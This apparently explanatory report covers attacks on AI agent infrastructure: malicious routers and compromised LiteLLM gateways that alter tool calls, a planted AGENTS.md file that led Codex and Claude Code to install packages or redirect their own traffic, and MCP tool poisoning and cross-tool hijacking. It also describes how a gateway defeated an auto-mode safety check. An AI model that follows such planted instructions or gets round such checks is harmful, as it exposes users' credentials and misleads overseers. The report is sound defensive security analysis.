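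Because malicious calls are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. If a router altered one command in 10,000, a gate with a 1% false-alarm rate would block about 100 benign commands for each malicious one it stopped. Screening with a 6.7% rate would raise about 670 false alarms. A developer who has dismissed hundreds of warnings may well dismiss the real one, so screening is more useful for deciding which calls a person should look at first.

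All these defences judge whether a call looks dangerous. As Xie and colleagues observe, a client-side check has only what the router delivered, with no original to compare it to. Such a check is useful for blocking harmful commands that the model really produced, but it can pass a harmless-looking command that the model never produced. Establishing where a call came from requires something from outside the client, such as a provider's signature on the response.

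### What a log of delivered responses can show

The third defence that Liu and colleagues tested is an *append-only log*, in which the client can add entries but not change old ones. For each exchange, the client records the request, the response, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection and a hash of the response as it arrived. Each entry takes up only about 1.26 kilobytes.

The log makes the damage from an attack easier to trace, but it doesn't stop the attack. If a router turns out to be malicious, its users can find every session that passed through it, search for a package they now know is harmful and work out which keys to replace. The log can also become a target. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), an analysis of the same study, warns that the session logs of coding tools record everything the tools read, including passwords in settings files. Crosley recommends removing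 secrets from each request before logging it and storing the log where the router can't reach it.

An auditor cannot tell from this log what the provider sent, however well the client protects it. The client receives only the response the router delivers, so it stores that response and its hash. By recomputing the hash, an auditor can check that nobody has changed the stored copy since the client wrote it. The hash still matches if the router replaced the provider's response, because the client computed it after the replacement. The connection details don't help either, since they describe the client's connection to the router, not the router's connection to the provider.

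Records of this kind can lead people to blame the model even when nobody is attacking. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined ten harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and found that all ten changed some tool calls before they reached the program that executed them. When the researchers judged failures in production use from the record of calls and results, they attributed 95.1% to the model, but the path between the model and the executing program had caused more than half.

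To remedy this, the researchers in that study observed what each hop received and found the first one that had changed the call. This could take several rounds, because one change can hide another further along. On one path, 55.1% of the failures appeared only after the researchers repaired the first faulty hop.

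## Gateways and client settings taken over by attackers

An attacker who takes over an honest company's gateway has the same power over tool calls as the operator of a malicious router. Users get no warning, because the gateway's address and the bill stay the same. An attacker can instead change a setting in the agent client so that it sends its requests to a different server.

### Why attackers want a gateway

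Many companies run their own copy of the LiteLLM gateway. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, such a server holds the company's keys for every provider, controls access and budgets, and keeps audit logs. The traffic it handles includes source code, customer data and any passwords that staff paste in. If the company uses the gateway to connect agents to tools, the server also holds the credentials for those tools.

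A gateway can store the providers' real keys and give each team or user a *virtual key* that works only on that gateway. Microsoft (2026) recommends this because a company can then limit one team's spending without sharing a master key. But a break-in at the gateway can expose all the real keys, so Microsoft advises companies to protect it as strictly as their most sensitive stores of secrets.

Attackers actively look for these servers. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports that honeypots, decoy servers that record what visitors try to do, received about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrative interface between February and June 2026. About 1,000 of these were to the function that changes the gateway's configuration. Techzine describes a larger campaign that the security firm Pillar Security observed between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar's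 honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI services, an average of 972 a day, by groups that found open servers, checked that they worked and made money from the access. These counts don't show how many real gateways attackers have entered.

### The malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Companies and developers would install the malicious code themselves, so the attackers did not have to break into any company's gateway.

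*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the chief executive and chief technology officer of the company behind LiteLLM, traces the incident to Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically whenever their team built the software. The build process did not specify an exact version of Trivy, and at some point it ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which also contained long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. The scanner did not need these credentials but could read them, which is how the attackers obtained them.

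The attackers then uploaded their packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, and by 16:00 they were gone from the registry. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a developer who reviewed it before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched a machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines and any secrets in the program's settings. It sent what it found to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. The code was in the gateway's server program, but people who had never set up a gateway could also get it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers may install LiteLLM as a component. The maintainers told anyone who had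 installed or run either version to treat every credential on the machine as stolen.

Customers who used the official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and everything it needs, were unaffected. The image is built from a fixed list of component versions and did not rely on the compromised PyPI packages. LiteLLM's hosted service was also unaffected. The people at risk were those whose installation took the newest version.

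The maintainers stopped all releases, replaced their credentials and brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response team. On 30 March they published version 1.83.0 through a rebuilt release process. Tests, security scans and publishing now run in separate environments. This change addresses the cause most directly, because a compromised scanner can no longer read the publishing credentials. The team also began replacing long-lived credentials with temporary ones and pinning its build tools to exact versions. It planned to wait before adopting new versions of third-party packages.

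LiteLLM has also signed its Docker images since the first builds of version 1.83.0. These signatures would not have exposed the March packages, because those were not Docker images. The maintainers published hashes of the older PyPI releases they had checked.

This account comes from the maintainers, who wrote most of it within a week. They described the incident as a "suspected" attack still under investigation and did not name the attackers. In August 2026 there were reports of arrests connected with a group called TeamPCP, which eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites as an example of how compromised developer tools can lead to large-scale credential theft.

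### Vulnerabilities in running gateways

A package can come from the right company, contain no malicious code, and still have mistakes that let attackers in. LiteLLM's clean release of 30 March fixed one vulnerability, rated high severity in OSV's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Researchers and attackers found others that the release had not fixed.

*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, gives the best evidence of what attackers do with gateways. Wiz ran honeypots that imitated LiteLLM and other AI services, and saw attackers exploit two LiteLLM vulnerabilities.

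| Vulnerability | What an attacker could gain | Evidence of exploitation | LiteLLM version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any logged-in user could change the gateway's configuration | Zenity Labs logged about 1,000 requests to the affected function | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | A logged-in user could run commands on the server | Wiz observed attacks, and Microsoft considers it the likely way into a real gateway | 1.83.7 |
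| CVE-2026-47101, CVE-2026-47102 and CVE-2026-40217 | Combined, they let an ordinary user become administrator and run code on the server | Obsidian Security demonstrated the attack but reports no real cases | 1.83.14 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Someone without a valid key could use the tools connected to the gateway | Wiz observed attacks | 1.84.0 |

Attackers could exploit the second vulnerability without a login by combining it with one in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM uses. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026. Wiz cites outside researchers who link the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine the two vulnerabilities.

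In late March, Dholakia and Jaff wrote that, as far as their investigation showed, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in. The last vulnerability in the table proved this wrong, since it affected every version before 1.84.0. They honestly reported what their review had found, but an overseer should not treat such a report as proof that a gateway was secure on a given day.

The full fix took more than two months, although the maintainers closed the most direct route to running code within days. Obsidian reported the three vulnerabilities on 19 February and dates the release that completed the fixes to 25 April. GitHub lists that release under 2 May, according to The Hacker News (2026). Companies that run their own gateway also have to install each update before it protects them.

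Wiz found that the attackers knew LiteLLM well. They searched the running program's memory for the gateway's master key, which an ordinary disk search would miss, and checked which models they could reach. In one type of attack, they installed a cryptocurrency miner and then deleted its files, so the miner kept running but left little on the disk to examine.

Microsoft investigated a LiteLLM gateway that attackers had taken over. The attackers stole provider keys, the master key and the password to the gateway's database, then copied the model configuration and virtual keys from that database. They also installed mining software and gave themselves a way to return. In a separate case, attackers altered RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with a language model, so that it captured any provider key an administrator entered afterwards. A company that replaced its stolen keys before removing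 this code would have given the attackers the new keys too.

Neither Microsoft nor Wiz reports that attackers altered a model's responses. Stolen keys and computing power are easy to turn into money, so many attackers may have no interest in the traffic. But neither kind of investigation could easily have detected a changed tool call. A honeypot has no real developer using an agent through it, and Microsoft's evidence mostly shows which programs ran on the machines and which files they changed.

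### From a stolen gateway to a false tool call

Obsidian showed that an attacker who controls a gateway can also take over its users' machines. Its researchers took over their own LiteLLM server and connected Claude Code to it in auto mode. The gateway replaced the model's response with a tool call the researchers had chosen, and interfered with auto mode's automatic safety check so that the action appeared acceptable. Claude Code executed the call, which gave the researchers control of the developer's computer.

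Fu and colleagues measured the same weakness with a router built for research. Obsidian's demonstration also shows that the attacker can start as an ordinary user of a gateway that the company itself runs. The compromised gateway also removed the signs of the false tool call from the client's next request before forwarding it, so the provider never received them.

Updating the software fixes the known vulnerabilities, but anyone with administrator access to a fully patched gateway can still alter responses. Obsidian therefore recommends that companies treat a gateway administrator account as equivalent to control of the whole server and limit the number of such accounts. It also advises them to check the installed code and configuration directly, because the admin web page does not list everything that runs on each request.

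### Client settings that redirect model traffic

An agent client has a setting that controls where it sends its requests. Companies need this setting to connect their staff to a gateway. If an attacker changes it, the server at the new address becomes a router that the user never chose, and it can read whatever the client sends, including the user's login credentials.

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack in which the agent changes its own settings. Coding agents read instruction files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, from the folder in which they start. Developers use these files to explain how a project works. Forever found a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knows how it got there. It contained instructions for Codex to install a known malicious package, but Forever's monitoring software blocked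 the installation before any code ran.

Forever then ran its own tests, which are summarised in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026). With the file from the customer's machine, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. It first changed its own settings for the whole computer, so later sessions would run the command whichever project the developer opened. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the malicious package. Forever ran the real one once, in an isolated virtual machine.

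In the test on Claude Code, the researchers wrote a new file asking the agent to change the model's address so that requests would go to a server they controlled. Claude Code did so about 50% of the time. Each redirected request carried the user's login token, a digital key that keeps the user signed in. Markovic notes that Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones.

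The two percentages do not show which product is safer, because the researchers used different files and had different goals. Forever did not find redirected traffic on the customer's machine, where the planted file tried to install a package. Only the researchers' own test redirected Claude Code. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) adds that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also an advertisement.

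Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, and one employee may be enough to put a company in that half, so this does not mean that half of developers do it. VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) cites Forever's count of more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions that started in Downloads on customers' machines. Without the total number of sessions, it is hard to say how common the habit is.

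The file may also be easier to notice than Forever suggests. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked for approval first. The user must also start an agent in the Downloads folder. David advises never doing this there or in any other folder whose contents someone else can change.

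Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That is reasonable for the file, but a client could still block the model from changing where requests go, or require approval that only a person can give. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic had released three patches in six months against attacks through configuration files, which suggests that vendors can fix related problems. Those attacks used files that the client reads as settings, whereas Forever's file led the model to change the settings.

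Forever's attack begins as a prompt injection, because it depends on the model following a planted instruction. Once the setting has changed, the attacker can read the traffic without persuading the model again. Even a later session in a folder with no malicious text will send its requests to the same server if the changed setting applies there too.

### Logs after a takeover

Companies set up a gateway partly to have a single record of what their agents do. After a takeover, the attacker may control the program that writes this record and have the password to any database that stores it. The attacker can then leave a false tool call out of the log, or record it as if the model had produced it. An overseer who finds nothing unusual in the log can't tell from the log alone whether nothing happened or someone removed the evidence.

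Even an unaltered log can lead an overseer to blame the wrong person. A gateway identifies its users by their virtual keys, and the attackers in Microsoft's case had copied those keys. A request made with a stolen key would appear in the log under the team or employee who owned the key, even if the time, model and text were all correct. Stolen provider keys cause the same problem in the provider's records, where the attacker's requests appear under the company's account.

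A company can copy log entries to a separate system as the gateway writes them. If the attacker can't reach that system, the entries from before the takeover remain reliable. The attacker controls what the gateway sends after that, so the overseer needs to know when the takeover began, which can be hard to establish. In the RAGFlow case, several days passed between what may have been the first probing and the first sign of the attackers running code. Microsoft could not say with confidence which vulnerability they had used.

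Microsoft reconstructed these intrusions largely from records of the programs that ran on each machine. Such records can show that a gateway started a program it did not need, which is good evidence of a break-in. They do not normally include the model's responses, so investigators cannot use them to tell whether the gateway altered a response on its way to the client.

To detect a false call, an overseer would have to compare the provider's copy of the response with the client's. The two would have differed in Obsidian's demonstration. But the false call also gave the researchers control of the developer's computer, where a client normally keeps its log, so a real attacker could have altered the client's copy too. The comparison is much safer if the client sends its log entries to another machine before executing the call.

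When an attacker redirects a client, the company's gateway remains uncompromised and its log is still correct, but the log has no entries for the redirected sessions because their requests never reached the gateway. An overseer who reads only that log may think the developer has stopped using the agent. Finding the missing sessions requires other evidence, such as network records from the developer's computer or changes to the company's code that no logged session explains.

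eSecurity Planet advises companies to review every credential, tool connection and outside service that a compromised gateway could reach. Code hosts, package registries and cloud services keep their own records of what happened, and an attacker who controls only the gateway cannot rewrite them. With stolen credentials, however, the attacker can act on those services directly, and their records will attribute the actions to the company.

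## MCP servers that mislead the model or misuse its access

An MCP server should receive much less of a conversation than a router does, but it supplies text that the model reads, both in its tool definitions and in the results of calls. It also carries out the calls, often with access to the user's files, email or cloud accounts. Researchers have mostly demonstrated ways for a dishonest server to mislead the model, but attackers in the known incidents mostly misused the server's access instead.

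### An MCP exchange, step by step

In the build repair, the client ran `npm install lodash` through a tool on an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision of the standard, defines the rules for such an exchange.

1. **The client connects to the server.** It starts a local server as a program on the user's machine, or contacts a remote one over the internet. A local server runs with the user's own permissions, so a malicious one can do harm as soon as it starts. The user sees the server's name in the settings and perhaps a login page. The name proves little, because two servers can use the same one.
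2. **The client asks for a list of tools.** The server returns its tool definitions. These may include annotations, such as a label that a tool only reads data. A dishonest server can write anything here, and can return a different list next time. The standard recommends that applications show users which tools the model has, but a list of names does not reveal the full descriptions.
3. **The client places the definitions in the model's context.** It sends them to the provider together with the user's message and the definitions from any other servers. Each server can therefore influence the whole session. The user normally sees none of this text.
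4. **The client sends a tool call.** The server receives the tool's name and arguments, and can do something different with them or something extra. It can also reply that it needs more input, such as a username, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer. A dishonest server could ask for information that the tool does not need. The standard recommends showing the arguments to the user before sending them, which reveals what the server will receive but not what it will do.
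5. **The server returns a result.** The client passes the result to the model in its next request. A dishonest server can invent the result or hide instructions in it. If the definition specifies a format for results, the client can check the format but not the truth of the contents. The user may see only the model's summary.

If a server installed a different package but returned the output of a normal lodash installation, it would leave the same misleading log as a compromised client. An overseer would again need evidence from the disk or the package registry.

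### Instructions hidden in tool definitions

In its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), the security firm Invariant Labs described an attack it called tool poisoning, in which a server hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The tool looks harmless to the user, but the model reads the full description and may follow the instructions. Invariant warned that this could lead to unauthorised actions and the theft of sensitive data. It named Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and the coding tool Cursor among those exposed.

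The attack is a prompt injection, but the malicious text arrives before the agent has opened any web page or document. It can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool, because the client puts the tool's definition in the model's context. The underlying reason, Willison wrote at the time, is that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

The MCP standard now addresses part of the problem by treating every annotation as only a hint (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must distrust annotations by default and decide how much weight to give them based on what they know about the server. A client should therefore not skip a permission prompt just because an unknown server has labelled its tool as read-only.

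Tool descriptions are harder to distrust because the model needs them to know what a tool does. A client can scan them for suspicious instructions, but *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which attackers got past such scanners by adapting the wording of the descriptions.

An overseer can investigate a poisoned definition only if someone has kept it. A log of only calls and results would contain the harmful call but not the text that led to it, so the model would appear to have acted on its own. The client includes the definitions in its requests to the provider, so a log of complete requests would preserve them. The standard recommends that clients log tool usage for audit, but its page on tools has no recommendation to keep the definitions.

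### Definitions that change after approval

A user may approve a tool once and then use it for months. In an example Willison published in April 2025, the user approves a safe-looking tool on the first day, and by the seventh day it is sending the user's API keys to an attacker. Security researchers call this a "rug pull".

Honest servers also need to change their definitions when they add a feature or correct a mistake, so the July 2026 rules allow the list of tools to change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients when the list changes. A dishonest server can simply not send the notice, and the rules for tool lists do not require the client to ask the user for approval again.

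According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server must now state how long its list stays fresh, and clients can store the list for that long. Both changes in that revision affect how soon anyone would notice a change to the list. Storing the list may delay a malicious change, but also delays an honest correction by just as much.

The list also must not vary between connections, so an auditor who connects separately to an honest server should get the same definitions as the user. But the list may still depend on the caller's permissions. A dishonest server could exploit this exception, or simply break the rule, to show the auditor a harmless definition while giving the user's agent a poisoned one. The overseer therefore needs the definitions that the user's own client received.

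A client can detect changed definitions without the server's help. It stores a hash of each definition the user approved, compares it with the hash of the current one, and asks the user to approve again if they differ. Companies can do the same centrally. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Microsoft recommends a registry of approved definitions, so that a gateway can flag any change. The comparison covers only the text of the definition, so it won't detect a server that keeps its definition but changes the code behind it.

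### One server's influence on another's tools

Many agents use several servers at once, which lets a malicious server's definitions change how the model uses a trusted server's tools or what data it sends them. This is known as shadowing. It can also happen by accident if two servers both offer a tool called "search", so the standard recommends that clients add a server label to each tool's name. The label keeps the names distinct, but the model still reads the malicious description.

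Li, Cui and colleagues studied this problem systematically in *Les Dissonances*, a paper presented at the security conference NDSS 2026. They call it cross-tool harvesting and polluting. The malicious tool's description makes it seem useful alongside a popular tool, so the model calls both. The malicious tool can then collect data the agent is handling (harvesting) or corrupt it (polluting).

Li and colleagues define the takeover in terms of probabilities. Let *S* be the agent's current context and *T\** the set of legitimate tools that the model is most likely to choose in it. A malicious tool *t* hijacks the choice if

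Pr(*T\** ∪ {*t*} | *S*) ≥ Pr(*T\** | *S*) + ε, for some ε > 0.

In other words, the model is more likely to choose the usual tools together with *t* than the usual tools alone. The attack's definition also requires the agent's output to stay close to what it would have been without *t*, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

In one demonstration, a malicious tool changed the keywords of a YouTube search about a political candidate, so the agent received misleading videos from a search tool that was working correctly. In other demonstrations, malicious tools collected names, addresses and medical searches.

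The researchers built a program called Chord to find out how many tools were open to such attacks. It took a real tool, generated malicious companions for it, and ran an agent on tasks that called for the real tool. They tested 66 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two frameworks for building agents. Chord could hijack the agent's choice of tools for at least 75% of them. Among those, it could harvest data for 72% and pollute data for 68%, or roughly 54% and 51% of all the tools tested. Protections from earlier research did not prevent the attacks.

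The 75% refers to potential victims, not malicious tools. It doesn't measure how many agents would be hijacked in practice, because every test started with a malicious tool already available to the agent. The tools came from the two frameworks rather than from MCP servers, though an MCP client gives the model descriptions from several sources in much the same way.

An action log is fairly useful against this attack because the malicious tool works through calls that the model makes. An overseer would find an extra call just before or after the expected one, along with its input and output. The overseer would still have to recognise that the extra tool was unnecessary, despite the plausible reason given in its description.

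### Incidents of misused access

In September 2025, Koi Security reported a malicious package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email. From version 1.0.16 on, the package forwarded its users' emails to the attacker. BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems* describes this as the first documented attack of its kind. The security firm Bishop Fox concludes that a package with a clean history may later become malicious.

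An agent's log would have been little help here, because the extra copy was sent from inside the server. The log would have shown only that the model asked the server to send an email and that the call succeeded. The email service's records would have been more useful, since they could show a recipient that the tool call did not name.

A flaw at a hosting company can put many MCP servers at risk at once. In 2025 the security firm GitGuardian disclosed a flaw in Smithery, a service that runs MCP servers for their developers. The flaw could have given an attacker control of more than 3,000 servers. Developers could not have prevented this by writing honest servers and reviewing their code, because the flaw was in Smithery itself.

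The Mittwald breach of 2026 also began with a legitimate server. Mittwald is a German web host used mainly by agencies that build websites. Its MCP server let customers' AI assistants manage their sites through mStudio, the company's control panel. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers compromised 56 customer projects and went undetected for eight days.

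*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) gives the timeline from Mittwald's own report. The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October, then behaved like an ordinary customer for several days. On 27 October he registered a new account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November and switched off the MCP server.

The attacker read *session tokens*, which keep a user logged in after the password check. Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach, without a password or a second login step. Mittwald said that only customers who had used the MCP server were affected. Until it cancelled all the tokens, the attacker could act in mStudio with those customers' rights, so records that identify users by their sessions could attribute the attacker's actions to them.

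As of 13 November, Mittwald had not disclosed what the flaw was, and it was unclear whether it was in the company's own code or in an open-source MCP library. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, reports a second attack on the night before 12 November, this time through the company's website. The MCP server was still offline. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, because some steps were only seconds apart, but it could not clearly distinguish AI tools from ordinary scripts.

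In late November 2026, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* reported that the security firm Apiiro had found malicious servers that claimed to help users of two cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, the servers started programs that stole data and replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' own. In an isolated test, the malicious code ran before the agent made its first tool call. A permission prompt for a tool call would have come too late to stop it, and a log of tool calls would not record it.

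The attackers had also made the servers look popular. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts. One of the attackers' projects came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make. The attackers' 23 cryptocurrency addresses had received about $49,900, but this total doesn't measure victims' losses, and Apiiro published no count of victims.

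None of these attacks depended on the model following a malicious instruction. Poisoned definitions may be rarer than the attention they receive suggests, but they may also be harder to notice. People investigate stolen money and unfamiliar logins, but they can mistake a strange tool call for an error by the model.

### Surveys of public servers

OX Security, a company that sells security software, examined 15,465 servers listed in five public registries. Many shared an internet address, and after removing duplicates the researchers had 5,095 hostnames. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), which one of OX's own researchers wrote, gives the results as shares of hostnames:

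- 15.6% led to machines outside the United States, including 19 hostnames in China and 18 in Russia.
- 2.3%, or about 117, no longer led anywhere. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.
- 0.45%, or about 23, went through services that people use to make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet.

The expired domains are the most direct danger. A new owner would receive requests from any agent still configured to use the old server, and could reply with their own tool definitions. A server's location outside the United States may matter to a company with rules about where its data goes, but it isn't evidence that the server is malicious. The survey does not report how many servers were malicious or how many agents used them.

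OX also found no review of servers in these registries. It warns that even reviewing the source code would not show that a remote server is safe, because the operator can run code that differs from the public version.

*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a scan by the internet-monitoring company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in April 2026. Some operators intend their servers to be public, so exposure alone is not a fault.

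### Pinning versions and dependencies

*Pinning* a program means configuring it to run one exact version, so new releases don't install automatically. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to a version before 1.0.16 would not have received the release that forwarded email. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious, and a user can't pin a remote server, because its operator decides what runs there.

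Pinning can also fail on a local machine. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network-security company Corelight examined an administrator's workstation whose MCP servers were all pinned. Over five weeks, one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the encryption library and the MCP development kit.

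The configuration had fixed the version of the server but not the versions of the packages it depended on. The server's developers had published a *lock file*, a list of exact versions and hashes for all those packages. The program that started the server did not use this file and fetched current versions from the public registry whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

The changed packages were ordinary updates, and Corelight does not report that any were malicious. But a hijacked release may be available for only minutes or hours, as with the LiteLLM packages in March, and frequent rebuilding makes a machine more likely to install one. In one week, this workstation's servers connected more than 1,600 times to 11 management systems, one of which controlled the company's firewall. Malicious code in any dependency would have had the same access.

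Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry, either every time the server starts or whenever someone installs or rebuilds it. The sample was not random, so the share among all MCP servers could be quite different.

The remedy worked in a small trial. Corelight installed five servers once from their lock files, started them directly and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times over two weeks, and their installed packages always matched the original list. But frozen software misses security fixes, so someone has to review and update the frozen list regularly. When Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions it would otherwise have fetched.

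An action log therefore needs more than the server's version number, because two entries can name the same release even though different code was running. If the client also recorded a hash of the complete package list at each start, an overseer could tell which sessions had used a package that later turned out to be malicious.

### Registries and scanners

A registry can review servers before it lists them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 servers in the company's own directory, a small fraction of the number in OX's survey. A smaller catalogue is easier to check, but users who need a server it lacks will still install one from elsewhere.

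Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, pins the servers in its catalogue to a specific version of their source code. Each update needs a separate proposal, which two AI coding agents review for risky or malicious behaviour before a person makes the final decision. Docker acknowledges that attackers could manipulate these agents through text in the code they review. Bishop Fox recommends that companies keep an internal registry and review each new version before updating a pin.

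Automated scanners would reduce the work of vetting tools if they were reliable. Hu and colleagues tested several, including VirusTotal, a general malware service, and three scanners that Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group made for AI tools. They used coding models to produce 1,300 tools with only malicious functions, added malicious functions to 5,727 real tools from public MCP directories, and set aside another 4,846 real tools as harmless examples.

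Hu and colleagues found that existing methods missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. This is a serious problem for a registry, because a stricter setting would block more honest developers and a looser one would let through more attacks. The researchers made the malicious tools themselves, so the results do not show how often scanners miss tools written by real attackers. The tools treated as harmless came from public directories, and a few may have had problems.

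Scanners that read code also cannot examine a remote server that offers only an address. A scanner that looks for malicious packages would not have checked the fake cryptocurrency servers, because users copied them directly from GitHub. When a server runs locally, a sandbox helps by limiting what it can reach, even if nobody has recognised it as malicious. OWASP's *MCP04:2025*, guidance from a non-profit security organisation, recommends restricting each server's access to files and the network. But a server that sends email needs access to email, so a sandbox alone would not have stopped postmark-mcp.

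### Signed tool definitions

A tool definition in the July 2026 revision contains a name, a description, the formats of its arguments and results, and optional items such as icons and annotations. It has no field for a signature. A client that connects to a remote server over TLS can check which web address the definition came from, but not who wrote it or whether it is the version a reviewer examined.

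The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), proposed in 2025, would have a tool's publisher sign each version of the tool's definition and the client check the signature. A changed definition would need a new signature, and the client could then ask the user to approve it. This would expose changes by an intruder who lacks the signing key, and would make it hard for a publisher to change an approved definition unnoticed.

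The signature proves where the definition came from and that it is unchanged, but not that the tool is harmless or does what the definition says. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed an accurate description of an email tool and still forwarded every message. A receipt signed by the server for each call has a similar weakness, because a dishonest server can sign a false result.

Signatures don't prevent one server from influencing another's tools either, because the malicious definition would have a valid signature from its own author. A user who trusts the wrong publisher would also get a valid signature, so the client needs a reliable way to connect a key with a company or person.

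A router could still alter a tool definition after the client has checked its signature, because the client sends the definition to the provider through the router. The model would then read the altered text. To prevent this, the provider would have to check the signature as well, or the client would have to sign the whole request.

For an overseer, signed definitions would be most useful as evidence of who is responsible. If the log contains a poisoned definition with a valid signature, the publisher can't plausibly claim that someone else inserted the instructions, unless an attacker had stolen the signing key. Without a signature, the publisher could blame the client or whoever kept the log.

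### Authorisation changes up to July 2026

MCP's security work has focused on *authorisation*, the rules for who may use a server and what that server may reach. The standard builds on OAuth, a common system that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives an access token from an *authorisation server*, which checks the user's login. Dhamsania traces the changes to authorisation through five versions of the standard.

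| Version | Main change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None specified; developers chose their own method |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to a named server, so that a malicious server cannot obtain tokens meant for other services |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves, through a published document |
| July 2026 | Checks on which authorisation server sent a reply, and retirement of an older way to register clients |

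The July 2026 check prevents a client that uses several authorisation servers from confusing one with another. The client must verify a server's identity if a reply includes it, but the check has a gap because servers are only advised to include it. Clients must also store credentials separately for each server and never reuse them with a different one.

These rules protect users only if the software follows them. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that a malicious server could redirect the login exchange in clients built with MCP's official Python development kit. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 of the kit fixed the flaw.

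On 20 October, the project published five security notices about its TypeScript kit. One flaw could deliver a server's reply to the wrong client, and another led servers to accept tokens issued for a different service (Cornelißen, 2026, *MCP-SDK*). For three of the five, including these two, developers had to change their own code or settings after installing the update, so a server running the latest version of the kit can still be vulnerable.

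The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that must keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. Kale warns that anyone who can read a handle in the conversation may try to use it. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a server with user logins check the caller's permission every time it receives a handle. Akamai, a company that sells web security services, concludes that the revision removes the risk of hijacked protocol sessions but leaves developers to build more of the protection themselves.

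Authorisation can limit the damage from a bad server. If Mittwald's tokens had each opened only one project, or only allowed reading, the attacker would have gained less from each stolen token. But authorisation controls which accounts and data a server can reach, not what the server does with them. Users had installed postmark-mcp to handle their email, so it needed no further permission to forward a copy.

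## Proving which model answered and what it said

Suppose the log of the build repair lists Claude Opus 5 as the model that produced the call to install lodash. The client copied that name from a field in the response. The router controls that field, as Wu and colleagues point out, and also chooses where to send the request. If it had used a cheaper model and put "Claude Opus 5" in the reply, the log entry would be the same.

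A router can profit by billing for an expensive model while running a cheap one. This also misleads overseers, because their evidence is about the wrong model. A safety team may blame Opus 5 for something another model did, or trust it because another model behaved well.

The router also controls the token counts in a log. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to 20 routers and to the official services, and five of the routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. At one of the five, account balances showed that customers paid for the extra tokens. A customer can't tell whether these routers added hidden text to the requests or just inflated the count.

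### An audit of three unofficial services

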